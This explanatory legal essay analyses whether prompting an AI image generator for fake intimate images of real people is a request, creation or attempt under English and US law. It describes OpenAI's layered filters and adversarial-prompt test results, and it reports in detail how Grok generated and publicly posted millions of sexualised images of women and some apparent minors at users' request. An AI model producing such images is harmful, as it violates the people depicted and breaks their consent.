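# Criminal liability for asking AI to generate unlawful content, and what it means for how AI systems refuse

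## What the laws are aimed at and how AI systems screen requests

Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to request a fake intimate image of a real adult without that person's consent. *Requesting the creation of purported intimate image of adult*, the section of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* that creates the offence, applies "regardless of whether the purported intimate image is created". In *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper interprets the change as a recognition that harm begins before anyone shares an image.

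This matters to companies that run image generators because, under a request offence, a user may already have broken the law by the time the system refuses, even though it produces no image. That is true only if a prompt (the text or image a user gives an AI system to tell it what to produce) counts as a request. The wording of the offence leaves some doubt, since it covers requests made to "persons".

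### The two kinds of material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, and it is synthetic when a computer made all or part of it. In the UK, possessing and generating CSAM, whether real or synthetic, were both crimes well before 2026, as the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) sets out. Synthetic images also do harm. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, point out that these images add to the material police must search to find children who are currently in danger, and that offenders use them to make new depictions of known victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, took action on 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The number of individual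 AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560 between those periods, but a larger share showed the most severe abuse.

The other kind is the non-consensual intimate image of an adult, which newspapers often call deepfake pornography. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that campaigners dislike that phrase because "pornography" implies consent. English law uses the term "purported intimate image". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which added the new offences to the older statute, defines this as an image that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state but is not, or is not only, a photograph or film of that person. Apparent age decides which body of law applies. If the predominant impression is of someone aged 18 or over, the law treats the person shown as an adult, even if some physical features look younger.

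Consent distinguishes the two kinds more clearly than age does. No one can consent on a child's behalf, so a system can refuse every sexual image of a child without knowing anything else. A sexual image of an adult may be lawful if the adult agreed to it, and usually neither the prompt nor the photograph shows whether they did.

Under earlier English law on adult images, liability began with sharing. The Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media* describes the offence, in force since 31 January 2024, of intentionally sharing, without consent, a photograph or film that shows or appears to show someone in an intimate state. That offence did not cover a man who made a fake nude of a colleague and kept it on his phone, or one who asked somebody else to make one and never passed it on. The law on child images also covered making and possession, but it too depended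 on there being an image, which a failed request does not produce. The UK government complained in 2025 that such images could be removed only after someone had created and shared them.

### Conduct, intention and attempt

Lawyers divide most crimes into a conduct element and a mental element. The conduct element is what the person did and any circumstances or results the crime requires. The mental element is what the person intended, knew or believed at the time. For the English request offence, the conduct is asking, and the required circumstance is that the person depicted does not consent. The mental element is that the accused meant to ask and did not reasonably believe the person consented.

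That list does not include a result. The companion offence of *creating* a purported intimate image has nearly the same mental element, but it requires that an image be created, which does not happen if the software refuses.

Criminal law has long treated trying to commit a crime as an offence in itself, called an attempt, if the conduct goes beyond preparation. Someone caught forcing a window in order to steal has attempted burglary, but someone who has only studied the street on a map has not. In cases between these, the prosecution and defence can argue at length over whether the accused had got past preparing. A request offence removes that argument for the conduct it covers, because the crime is complete once the person asks. The prosecution does not need to show how close the image came to existing.

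### Where a hosted service can stop a request

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, where the company can see how people use it, while a local model runs on the user's own machine. This difference determines nearly everything a developer can do about an unlawful request, and is easiest to see by tracing such a request through a hosted service. OpenAI has published enough about its image tools to make this possible, although Kale and colleagues note that developers generally disclose their safety mechanisms only in outline.

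OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) forbids using its services to sexualise people under 18. It says the company will ban anyone who tries to generate or upload child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The company added a milder response in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now interrupts attempts to find abusive material with a warning and a pointer to help, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. A 24-hour pause is hard to reconcile with an immediate ban unless the two rules cover different conduct, such as searching for existing material and trying to generate it.

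The next step is a filter on the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request against company policy before the image generator receives it. A second monitor then examines the text together with any uploaded picture. Checking them together matters because the same instruction about clothing may be harmless with a photograph of a shop mannequin and abusive with a photograph of a classmate.

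Developers also train the model itself to refuse, and they remove abusive images from the training data in the hope that it never learns to produce them. Using harmless stand-ins, Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blond people and, separately, on pictures of people in glasses. The models could then depict blond people in glasses, a combination absent from their training data. Removing abusive images therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce them, so a service also needs safeguards at a later stage.

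The output filter inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. It has the most information of all the automatic checks because it can judge the image itself instead of guessing from the prompt. But by the time it runs, an image already exists on the company's servers, if only for a moment, whereas blocking the prompt prevents the image from being made.

OpenAI tested its combined safeguards with prompts written to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, the larger of its two new models responded to 10.4% of the prompts with harmless images. Filters blocked another 89.1%, and the remaining 0.52% resulted in a forbidden image being shown. The previous version's rate was 2.07%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the test used deliberately difficult prompts and automated grading, these rates don't show how often ordinary users get such images. A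 US company also can't freely run the same test for CSAM, because generating it is illegal there even to check a safeguard.

Human review is the last step. OpenAI's staff look at material only after a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) has flagged it. That is usually too late to prevent an image from being generated, but a request can become evidence at this stage because the company reports requests for CSAM as well as uploads.

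When someone runs a model locally, there is no account to suspend and nobody reviews how the model is used. The model's trained refusals and perhaps a filter bundled by the developer are the only safeguards, and both run on a machine the user controls. Kale and colleagues conclude that content moderation is not feasible for open-source deployments and that users can easily reverse safety training. Ding and colleagues report tens of thousands of modified versions of openly published models designed to make non-consensual intimate images, mostly of women.

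However, hosting a model online does not ensure that its operator screens requests. The "nudifier" apps that Ding and colleagues describe as a multi-million-dollar economy are also online services, and their operators could screen every request but have built a business on not doing so. Screening too little can have consequences at a mainstream service too, as it did at the end of 2025 with a general-purpose chatbot that had a large public audience.

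### Grok, December 2025 to February 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Since December 2024, users have been able to send Grok requests in public threads on X and get its replies there. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain how this changed an older pattern of abuse. Previously, a person had to find a tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere. On X, the photograph was often already there, and Grok's reply was itself a public post, so the user only had to ask. A law against sharing such images does not clearly cover that user, because Grok's account did the posting.

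On 28 December 2025 Grok generated and posted an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) established that Grok had generated the widely quoted "apology" at a user's request, while xAI itself remained silent for days. On 29 December X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, according to an Independent report carried by Newswav. Two days later Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use rose sharply. People asked the chatbot to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual poses. The photograph very often belonged to someone else. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that nearly all mentions of Grok came in replies, and that 97.5% of those replies were under another person's post.

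X at first put the responsibility on users. TechSpot quoted a spokesperson as saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. But governments also put pressure on the company, and by 6 January Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, described protests from governments around the world. French ministers reported X to prosecutors, according to Zeale, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, urgently contacted X and xAI. KANGS Solicitors report that Ofcom then opened a formal investigation. The European Commission opened its own under the EU's Digital Services Act.

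On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users, who could still undress people as before, as Futurism observed. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone. X also tied part of its refusal policy directly to local law by promising, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, to stop users generating images of real people in such clothing wherever those images are illegal.

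The effect on X was quick. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that 53% of the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample from 25 December to 1 January contained people in minimal clothing, and that the share had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Grok's separate website and app still produced far more explicit images, including full nudity, and on 19 January AI Forensics was still finding sexual material that appeared to show minors.

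*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an article in The New York Times, conservatively estimates that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women between 31 December and 8 January. The reporters used data from an analytics company to count more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok in that period, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the 4.4 million through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to its table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That scales up to about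 three million sexualised images, almost two million of them showing women, which is fairly close to the Times estimate.

The number of images of children is much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated more than 23,000 in all. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before accounting for any mistakes about age. Bouchaud, checking by hand, found 30 images of very young-looking people in minimal clothing in a sample of the same size, though mostly from before the peak. "Sexualised" is also broader than "unlawful". The Center included swimwear, but a picture of an adult in a bikini does not necessarily show an intimate state in the English legal sense, and some of the adults may have consented.

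Parliament had already passed the English offences, which became law on 19 June 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert, but the government had not brought them into force, and critics accused it of delay. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) credits the Grok controversy with ending the delay. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told the House of Commons that the law would cover people who create such content or "seek to create" it, including on X. Her statement cannot settle the statute's meaning, but the government plainly believed it was criminalising prompts to a chatbot. The offences of creating and requesting such content both came into force on 6 February 2026.

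Abuse on X continued at a lower level. Fontana and colleagues collected public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which it had produced an image. In roughly 3%, a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. Private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found explicit fakes still on xAI's platform. These figures cannot show whether the new offence deterred anyone in England and Wales, because the data cover users everywhere and the methods changed between January and March. They also cover only images that Grok produced. No one outside the company knows how many people asked and were refused, and only an offence of requesting such images reaches those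 people.

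## The offence of requesting an intimate image in England and Wales

Section 66F of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* contains the request offence, and section 66E contains the offence of creating an intimate image. Sections 66G and 66H add definitions and a time limit for both. Much of section 66F specifies what counts as a request and what the person depicted must have consented to.

### What counts as a request

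A request can be "in general or specific terms", so someone who asks on a forum for a fake nude of a colleague commits the offence even without specifying details such as the pose or the room. A user who asks for a picture of a friend in a winter coat and receives a nude does not commit the offence, because the request must be intentional.

The offence turns on whether the person depicted consented to the request, rather than to the image. A woman might be happy for her partner to make a fake nude of her on his own computer and still object to his asking a stranger for one. *Requesting the creation of purported intimate image of adult* also treats consent to a request addressed to one artist as separate from consent to the same request posted where anyone can read it. She can also give a general consent that covers a particular request without her approving each one. When a court decides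 whether the accused reasonably believed that she consented, it considers all the circumstances, including any steps he took to find out.

Sometimes a customer only has to accept an offer the maker has advertised, so section 66F counts any act that "could reasonably be taken to be a request", such as agreeing to an offer or complying with its conditions. If someone offers to digitally undress the person in any photograph sent to them with £10, a customer who sends the photograph and the money has made a request, even if they write no message. Uploading a photograph to an app that advertises the same service seems very similar, but the offence may not apply if only software receives the upload.

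The section also covers a person who asks that an image, if anyone creates one, should include or exclude something in particular. This seems designed for people who join in after someone else has made a request. For example, in a thread where one user has already asked for a fake nude of a singer, another might ask only that it show her tattoo. Asking for the tattoo is enough, even if he never asked for the image itself. The same tests of consent and reasonable belief apply to his request for that detail.

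A person can commit the offence even if nobody creates the image, and even if somebody else also asked for it. So ten people who make the same request in one thread can each commit the offence. The recipient of the request can be anywhere in the world, so a person in Bristol cannot escape liability by using a maker overseas. That rule covers only the recipient's location. Section 66F does not say that a requester abroad commits an English offence because the woman in the picture lives in England.

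The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* limits the liability of people other than the one who makes the request. English law has separate crimes of encouraging or assisting an offence, and some of them require only a belief that one's act will help somebody commit it. The Act adds section 66F to a list of offences to which those belief-based crimes do not apply. A person who intends to encourage a request can still be liable, but one who only expects their act to help somebody make a request is not. This could matter to a company that knows some customers will misuse its product.

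### Creating an image, and edits that reveal nothing new

Modifying a photograph of a person does not count as creating a purported intimate image, and so falls outside the creation offence in section 66E, if the result shows nothing intimate that the original did not and adds no one to the picture. Someone who brightens or crops a nude that a former partner sent him does not commit this offence, although he would commit a different one by sharing the image without her consent. The exclusion would not apply if he added a second person to the picture.

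Section 66F gives "creating" the same meaning as section 66E, so the exclusion applies to requests too. Asking a friend or a service to sharpen an existing nude image is therefore not an offence under section 66F.

The exclusion is less clear for photographs of people in underwear, because the law treats breasts covered only by underwear as "exposed". The drafting leaves room for a defendant who removed the underwear from such a photograph to argue that the original already showed exposed breasts and that his edit revealed nothing new. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, since the original did not show the bare body and faking nudity is the conduct Parliament set out to punish.

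### Swimwear, swapped faces and drawings

Whether a swimwear edit is unlawful depends on the meaning of "intimate state", which the new offences take from the older law on sharing. A person is in an intimate state if the image shows them doing something a reasonable person would consider sexual, or shows all or part of their exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. These parts count as exposed if they are visible through wet or transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. The definition also covers using the toilet and related personal care.

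Swimwear does not appear in that list, so an edit that puts a clothed woman into an ordinary, opaque swimsuit is probably outside both offences, even if she finds it humiliating. That changes if the fabric is transparent, and may change if she is in a sexual pose. A very small bikini is harder to classify because the definition covers buttocks and breasts that are only partly exposed. The request offence depends on the image the user meant to ask for, so a court would have to decide what the user meant by a short instruction about a bikini. The rest of the conversation could settle that, for example if the user began with swimwear and then asked for progressively less clothing.

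Placing someone's face on another person's naked body is a much easier case. A convincing face swap appears to be a photograph of the victim but is only partly one, so it is a purported intimate image. The exclusion for harmless edits does not protect the maker. If he started from an ordinary portrait of the victim, the result shows nudity that the portrait did not. If he started from a nude photograph of someone else, he was not modifying a photograph of the victim at all.

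A purported intimate image must look like a photograph or film, so the offences don't cover an explicit cartoon of a real politician, even if everyone recognises her. They do cover a digital painting realistic enough to pass for a photograph. Requests are less clear-cut, because people often don't mention a style. If a user attaches a photograph and asks for the clothes to be removed, he almost certainly wants something that looks like a photograph. If he gives only a name and asks for a picture, the prosecution might have to rely on what the recipient of the request usually produces.

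The person must also be real. Elsewhere in this part of the 2003 Act, an image of a person includes an image of an imaginary person, but the 2025 Act excludes the new offences from that rule. A photorealistic nude of an adult who does not exist is therefore not a purported intimate image, unless it appears to be a photograph of a real person.

### Penalty, time limits and seized images

According to Bailie's (2026) briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, only magistrates' courts can try the two offences. The maximum sentence is six months' imprisonment, a fine, or both. If the government brought into force a provision of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* that lengthens sentences for minor crimes, the maximum prison term would rise to 51 weeks for offences committed after that. English law does not generally punish attempts at crimes that only magistrates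 can try, so someone who tries to create an image and fails is unlikely to be guilty of attempted creation. The request offence is therefore the main way to prosecute someone who asked for an image that was never created.

Prosecutors normally have six months from the date of a minor offence to begin a case. Section 66H lets them begin up to three years after the offence, provided they do so within six months of learning of evidence that they think is sufficient. If a man made a request on 1 March 2026 and the evidence reached the prosecutor on 1 February 2028, the case would have to begin by 31 July 2028. If the evidence arrived in January 2029, the three-year limit would apply first, and the case would have to begin by 28 February 2029. A prosecutor's certificate is conclusive about when the evidence arrived, so the defence cannot argue that the authorities had it earlier.

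Courts can take away property that an offender used to commit a crime. When the crime is requesting an image, the offence is complete before the image exists, so the image does not easily count as property used to commit it. The 2025 Act therefore requires courts to treat a connected image, "and anything containing it", as used for the offence, which can include a phone or laptop. An image is connected if it appears to show the person named in the request and the offender had it because of that request, even if it differs from the image he asked for.

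### From motive to consent

Before 31 January 2024, the offence of sharing private sexual pictures required an intention to cause distress, according to a West Midlands Police disclosure. The law that replaced it has a basic offence without that requirement, and more serious offences for sharing images for sexual gratification or to cause alarm, distress or humiliation.

The Conservative government announced a crime of creating sexual deepfakes in April 2024. The Star's *UK to criminalise the creation of intimate deepfake images* (2024) quoted Laura Farris, then minister for victims and safeguarding, as saying that making this material was "immoral, often misogynistic, and a crime". But the draft offence again depended on motive. It applied only to someone who acted for sexual gratification or to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, and it did not cover requests. The bill containing it fell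 when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election.

Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, then introduced her own bill, which was based on consent and also covered soliciting an image. The case for a consent test is partly that motive is hard to prove. Under a motive test, the prosecution must show why the maker created the image, sometimes with little evidence beyond a file on a phone, and he can say that he was joking or trying out the software. The violation is also much the same for the woman in the picture, whatever his motive. The main argument for a motive test is that it avoids criminalising people who mean no harm. Parliament addressed this concern with a defence of reasonable excuse, which the accused has to prove.

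The clause in the data bill adopted the consent test. It required no motive and covered requests by the time Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* described it as the government's "expedited response". The House of Lords adopted the bill on 11 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Bailie finds that some other countries have also introduced creation offences that do not require proof of motive.

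Because these offences no longer depend on motive, the law also no longer grades them by seriousness. A man who requests a fake nude to terrorise a former partner faces the same six-month maximum as one who asks out of curiosity. Parliament did grade by motive in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which creates an offence of taking an intimate photograph without consent. The basic version again carries the maximum for minor offences, but the maximum rises to two years if the photographer acted for sexual gratification or to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. The government had not brought that offence into force by July 2026. Parliament could in principle add a similar higher maximum for requests.

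The 2026 Act also made creating and requesting these images priority offences under the *Online Safety Act 2023* from 29 June 2026. Online services have specific duties to tackle priority offences.

### Charges and convictions

No charge or conviction under section 66F appears to have been reported by December 2026. This is weak evidence that the offence is going unused, because newspapers cover few magistrates' court cases and the offence was only ten months old.

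West Midlands Police, when asked specifically about both new offences, also said it had recorded none between 1 July 2025 and 28 February 2026, though the offences existed for only the last three weeks of that period. Over the same eight months, the force recorded 709 crimes of sharing or threatening to share intimate images. When it replied, ten of these had led to a charge or summons and 105 were still pending.

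Few recorded offences of sharing or threatening to share intimate images lead to a charge, which gives some idea of what to expect for the requesting offence. According to figures obtained by the domestic abuse charity Refuge, the proportion of recorded intimate image offences leading to a charge or summons fell from 5.8% in 2021–22 to 4.5% in 2024–25, while the number of recorded offences rose. Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (2026) gives two main reasons why cases fail. Victims often withdraw, sometimes out of fear. In about a quarter of all recorded offences, the police had a suspect and a willing victim, but problems with the evidence ended the case.

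A request that produces no image is probably even harder to prosecute. When an image is shared, the victim or someone she knows usually comes across it, but she may never learn of a request that an AI system refused. The police would have to hear about it from the company or another person who saw the request, or find it on a device they had seized for some other reason.

Even when the images are public, the person who requested them can be hard to find. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reports that police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several Grok cases. Victims said that X had not answered requests for information. Some of the users were anonymous or overseas.

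Fake intimate images do reach the courts as part of larger cases. In November, Tech Times UK's *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported the conviction of a man who had stalked a childhood friend using fake accounts, threatening packages and AI-generated intimate images of her. DNA evidence identified him. When an offender has done this much else, prosecutors have less need for an offence with a six-month maximum sentence. Section 66F matters most when the person only asked for an image, but the police are least likely to hear about those cases.

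## Is a prompt a request, an attempt or an act of creation?

When an image generator refuses a prompt for a fake nude of a real woman, whether the user has committed a crime in England and Wales may depend on whether the prompt counts as a request under section 66F. The section covers a request "directed to a particular person or persons" and a request made available to one or more persons or to people generally. An AI model is not a person in English law, and no court appears to have decided the question.

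A court could read the prompt as a request to the company that runs the model, as the user's own act of creating an image with a tool, or as an attempt to create one. More than one of these readings can be true of the same prompt. The choice between them matters more when the system refuses, because whether there was a crime can depend on it. If the system produces the image, the user has probably committed the creation offence under any of the readings.

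### A request to the company

Under the Interpretation Act 1978, "person" in a statute includes a company unless the context shows otherwise. A user who prompts a hosted model sends the prompt to the company that runs the model, and the company's software either generates the picture or refuses. If sending the prompt amounts to asking the company for the picture, section 66F applies even when the software refuses.

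Other parts of the statute fit this reading. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added an offence of making or supplying an image generator. In that offence, "a person" plainly includes a company, because another section makes directors liable if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance. The law firm Lawtons takes the view, in *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?*, that people who ask AI for explicit images of someone without consent commit the request offence.

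A prompt is hard to treat as a request because asking normally means communicating with somebody who can agree or say no, and nobody at the AI company reads most prompts. Similarly, a man who types a blackmail letter into an online word processor has not asked the software company to write it.

The peers who pressed for the offence also seem to have had human recipients in mind. Lord Ponsonby, then a justice minister, described the aim as criminalising "asking someone to commit the offence for you", according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025). In the same debate, Lord Browne compared the requester to a drug importer who telephones a supplier in Colombia. Baroness Owen's amendment, in the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* papers, was aimed at defendants who do not create an image themselves but "solicit another to do so". A week after the first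 debate, she read out messages that men had posted with clothed photographs of women, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). One man told readers to "do whatever you want to this woman".

Liz Kendall's *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026), however, treated the offences as covering people who use Grok on X. But courts consult parliamentary material only when a statute is ambiguous or obscure, or when its literal meaning is absurd, as the Court of Appeal noted in *R v Bowden* (1999). Even then, a minister's explanation seven months after an Act passed is poor evidence of what Parliament meant by it.

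The absence of a human reader is probably not fatal to the company reading. A customer who orders a book from an online shop has asked the company for it, even if software handles the order from start to finish. How well the comparison works depends on the service:

- A user who uploads a photograph to a "nudifier" service and pays has probably made a request to the company, because he has accepted its offer.
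- A general-purpose chatbot usually comes with terms that forbid such images. The company has made no offer, so the prosecution would have to show that typing a prompt is itself a request directed to the company. This could go either way.
- With a local model, no company receives the prompt, so the reading fails.

A user who replies to a woman's post on X by telling Grok to undress her has made a request that anyone can read. Section 66F covers a request that is available to "people generally" and not directed to a particular person, and if Grok is not a person, the user has not directed his request to one. The section does not require the people who can see the request to be the ones he wants to make the image, so it may not help him to argue that he was asking only Grok. Kendall may therefore be right about public threads on X, but this reasoning doesn't extend to a private chat.

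Staff at some companies also read private prompts that a classifier has flagged. That is a weaker basis for liability, because the offence requires making the request "so that it is available" to somebody, which suggests that the user must at least expect people to see it.

### The user as creator, and what "making" means

The alternative is to treat the model as a tool, like a camera, and the user as the person who creates the image with it. Section 66E does not specify how a person must create the image, and Lord Ponsonby told peers that the creation offence would be "tech neutral". The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also supports this reading. It defines an image generator as a "thing", which can be a program or a service, for creating purported intimate images or facilitating their creation.

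The closest guidance from the courts concerns child abuse images. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, it is an offence to "make" an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph (an image that appears to be a photograph) of a child. The Act does not define "make", and the courts have interpreted it very broadly.

Jonathan Bowden, a schoolteacher, had downloaded indecent images of boys from the internet and printed some of them. His lawyer argued that he possessed the images but had not made them, since "make" meant "create" and did not cover copying. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It gave the word its ordinary dictionary meaning, "to cause to exist; to produce by action, to bring about", and held that a person who downloads or prints an image makes a new copy of it. The court found his prison sentence excessive and replaced it with a conditional discharge.

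Later cases added a mental element. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the defendant had deliberately saved some images, while his browser had automatically cached others. The court held that he had made the saved images but not the cached ones, because the offence does not cover unintentional copying.

The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Graham Westgarth Smith, Mike Jayson* (2002) went further on both points. Smith had opened an email attachment containing indecent images of a girl. The court said that someone who opens an attachment is not guilty if he does not know that it contains, or is likely to contain, an indecent image of a child. But Smith's correspondence suggested that he had been looking for pictures of this girl, so a jury could conclude that he knew what to expect. Jayson had only browsed websites. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary, *R V (1) GRAHAM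 WESTGARTH SMITH (2) MIKE JAYSON (2002)*, the court held that voluntarily browsing so that indecent images of children appear on a screen, however briefly, is making them.

For child abuse images, then, it hardly matters whether the user or the company "created" the picture on the server. If a user asks for such an image and it appears on his screen, he has made it, just as Jayson did. The prompt is also good evidence of the mental element, as Smith's emails were. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, says they can charge AI-generated images as pseudo-photographs if the images would pass as photographs.

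Section 66E uses "creates" instead of "makes", and a court might read that word more narrowly, deciding, for example, that downloading a fake nude somebody else produced is not creating one. That reading would not help a user whose prompt produced a new picture. Even Bowden's lawyer accepted that the law covered people who put together new composite images.

A better argument for the user is that he did not control the result. A photographer chooses what to point the camera at, whereas someone who types a sentence leaves most of the picture to a model that a company designed and trained. Reeds Solicitors' *AI-Generated Indecent Images and UK Criminal Law* suggests that vague prompts could raise doubt about whether the user caused an indecent image to be made. The argument is weak when the prompt is explicit, because the picture shows what he asked for.

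The AI company may also be a creator. In July 2026, JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* reported that the MP Jess Asato's claim against xAI relied on provisions including section 66E. xAI had not yet filed a defence. A ruling that the company created an image would not necessarily clear the user who prompted it, since they could have created it together.

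If the model is only a tool, it is hard to punish a user for a refused prompt for an adult image, because the user has not created anything and a person does not make requests of a tool. There may be an exception when a service generates the image and an output filter then blocks it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* counts stored data that can be converted into an image as an image, so a file that the user never sees could be enough. The user intended the image to exist and caused its creation by prompting, which may complete the creation offence. But on this view, the user's liability could depend on whether the service blocked the prompt before generating the image or blocked the image afterwards. If the server is abroad, a court would also have to decide whether the creation took place in England and Wales.

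### Attempt

Attempt seems the most natural description of what the user did. Searching for an image generator and opening an account would probably be mere preparation. Once the user has sent an explicit prompt, he has nothing left to do, and the rest depends on the software.

He also can't defend himself by arguing that the model would never have produced the image. Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the full offence impossible, and the court judges his intention on the facts as he believed them to be. The usual example is a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket. He meant to steal, did all he could to steal, and failed only by chance. If impossibility were a defence, two users who sent the same prompt with the same intention could be guilty or innocent depending on how well each company had trained its model.

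This rule applies when the accused is wrong about the facts, but not when he is wrong about the law. Someone who asks for a picture of a colleague in an ordinary coat, wrongly believing that all fake pictures of real people are illegal, has not attempted a crime. A user who is sure that the system will refuse may also lack the intention needed for an attempt, because he is not trying to produce an image. The request offence is stricter on this point, because it requires only that he meant to ask.

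For adult images, however, a charge of attempt is unlikely to be available, because only magistrates can try the creation offence. The *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* expressly extends the law of attempt to low-value shoplifting, which magistrates normally try, but not to the section 66E offence.

The 2026 legislation does not appear to have changed this. A schedule to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* rewrites the time limits for prosecuting "summary offences", which only magistrates can try, and lists 66E and 66F among them. The list also includes the basic version of the new offence of taking an intimate photograph, but not the more serious versions that the Crown Court can try. The schedule was still not in force in July 2026, but it shows that Parliament regarded creating and requesting as summary offences.

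Prosecutors might instead use the law on encouraging or assisting crime. Lord Ponsonby told peers that once creating these images became an offence, encouraging somebody to create one would automatically be an offence too. The government accepted the case for a separate request offence largely so that the law would cover requests to makers anywhere in the world. But a user can encourage a crime only if there is somebody who could commit it, and software can't. The prosecution would have to argue that the user was encouraging the company, which raises the same doubt as section 66F. So if the system refuses before generating anything, a prompt for a fake intimate image of an adult is a crime only if it was a request to a person.

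A person can be guilty of attempting to make an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child because the Crown Court can try the full offence, as it did in Bowden's case. The attempt carries the same maximum sentence as the full offence. The prosecution must still prove that the user wanted an indecent image of a child. Without an image to show the jury, it has to rely on the prompt, the rest of the conversation and any other evidence the police find.

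Drawings are an exception within the law on images of children. The Crown Prosecution Service explains that cartoons and other images that would not pass as photographs come under a separate offence of *possessing* prohibited images. If a system refuses a prompt for a drawing, the prosecution would have to argue that the user attempted to possess the drawing.

### United States federal law

US federal law has no general crime of attempt, so prosecutors need a statute that covers attempts at the particular offence. One such statute, section 1466A of title 18 of the US Code, punishes anyone who knowingly produces, distributes or receives an obscene image of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, or who attempts to. The sentence is between five and twenty years in prison.

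An image can be criminally obscene even if the child it depicts is not real. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld a man's conviction for receiving three anime images of boys with an adult woman, and rejected his argument that the law required an actual child. Separate child pornography statutes, which do not require obscenity, cover pictures altered to show an identifiable real child.

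For an attempt conviction, federal courts generally require proof that the person intended to commit the crime and took a "substantial step" towards it. Sending an explicit prompt seems to be such a step. Obscenity is harder to prove when the system refuses. A jury must decide whether the work appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. With no image, it would have to decide this from the words of the prompt.

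In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors have already treated an AI user as the producer of the images the AI generated. The defendant has challenged parts of section 1466A on free-speech grounds.

The US also has a federal offence of soliciting child pornography, which the Supreme Court upheld by seven votes to two in *United States v. Williams* (2008). Williams had offered in an internet chat room to swap pictures of children, and an undercover agent replied. The statute punishes anyone who advertises, promotes or solicits material in a way that reflects a belief that it contains an obscene image of a minor or a sexually explicit image of a real one. The Court held that the Constitution does not protect offers to provide child pornography or requests to obtain it, and that a person can be guilty even if no such material exists, for example if they ask an undercover officer who has none.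 The Court compared this to attempt and conspiracy, where it is also no defence that the facts made the crime impossible.

*Williams* comes closer than any other American case to the English idea of a request offence, but it fits prompts imperfectly. The Court was considering people who communicate with other people, so a defendant could argue that nobody "solicits" anything from software. Users of image generators also usually know that the picture will be synthetic, so it is difficult to say they believed they were asking for an image of a real child. The prosecution would probably have to rely on the part of the offence that covers obscene images. An attempt charge is simpler because it doesn't depend on whether the user asked a person or a machine.

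When intimate images depict adults, federal criminal law focuses on publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish such images without consent, including realistic fakes, or who threaten to publish them. It does not punish asking for a fake or making one and keeping it, although some state laws go further.

### How the outcomes compare

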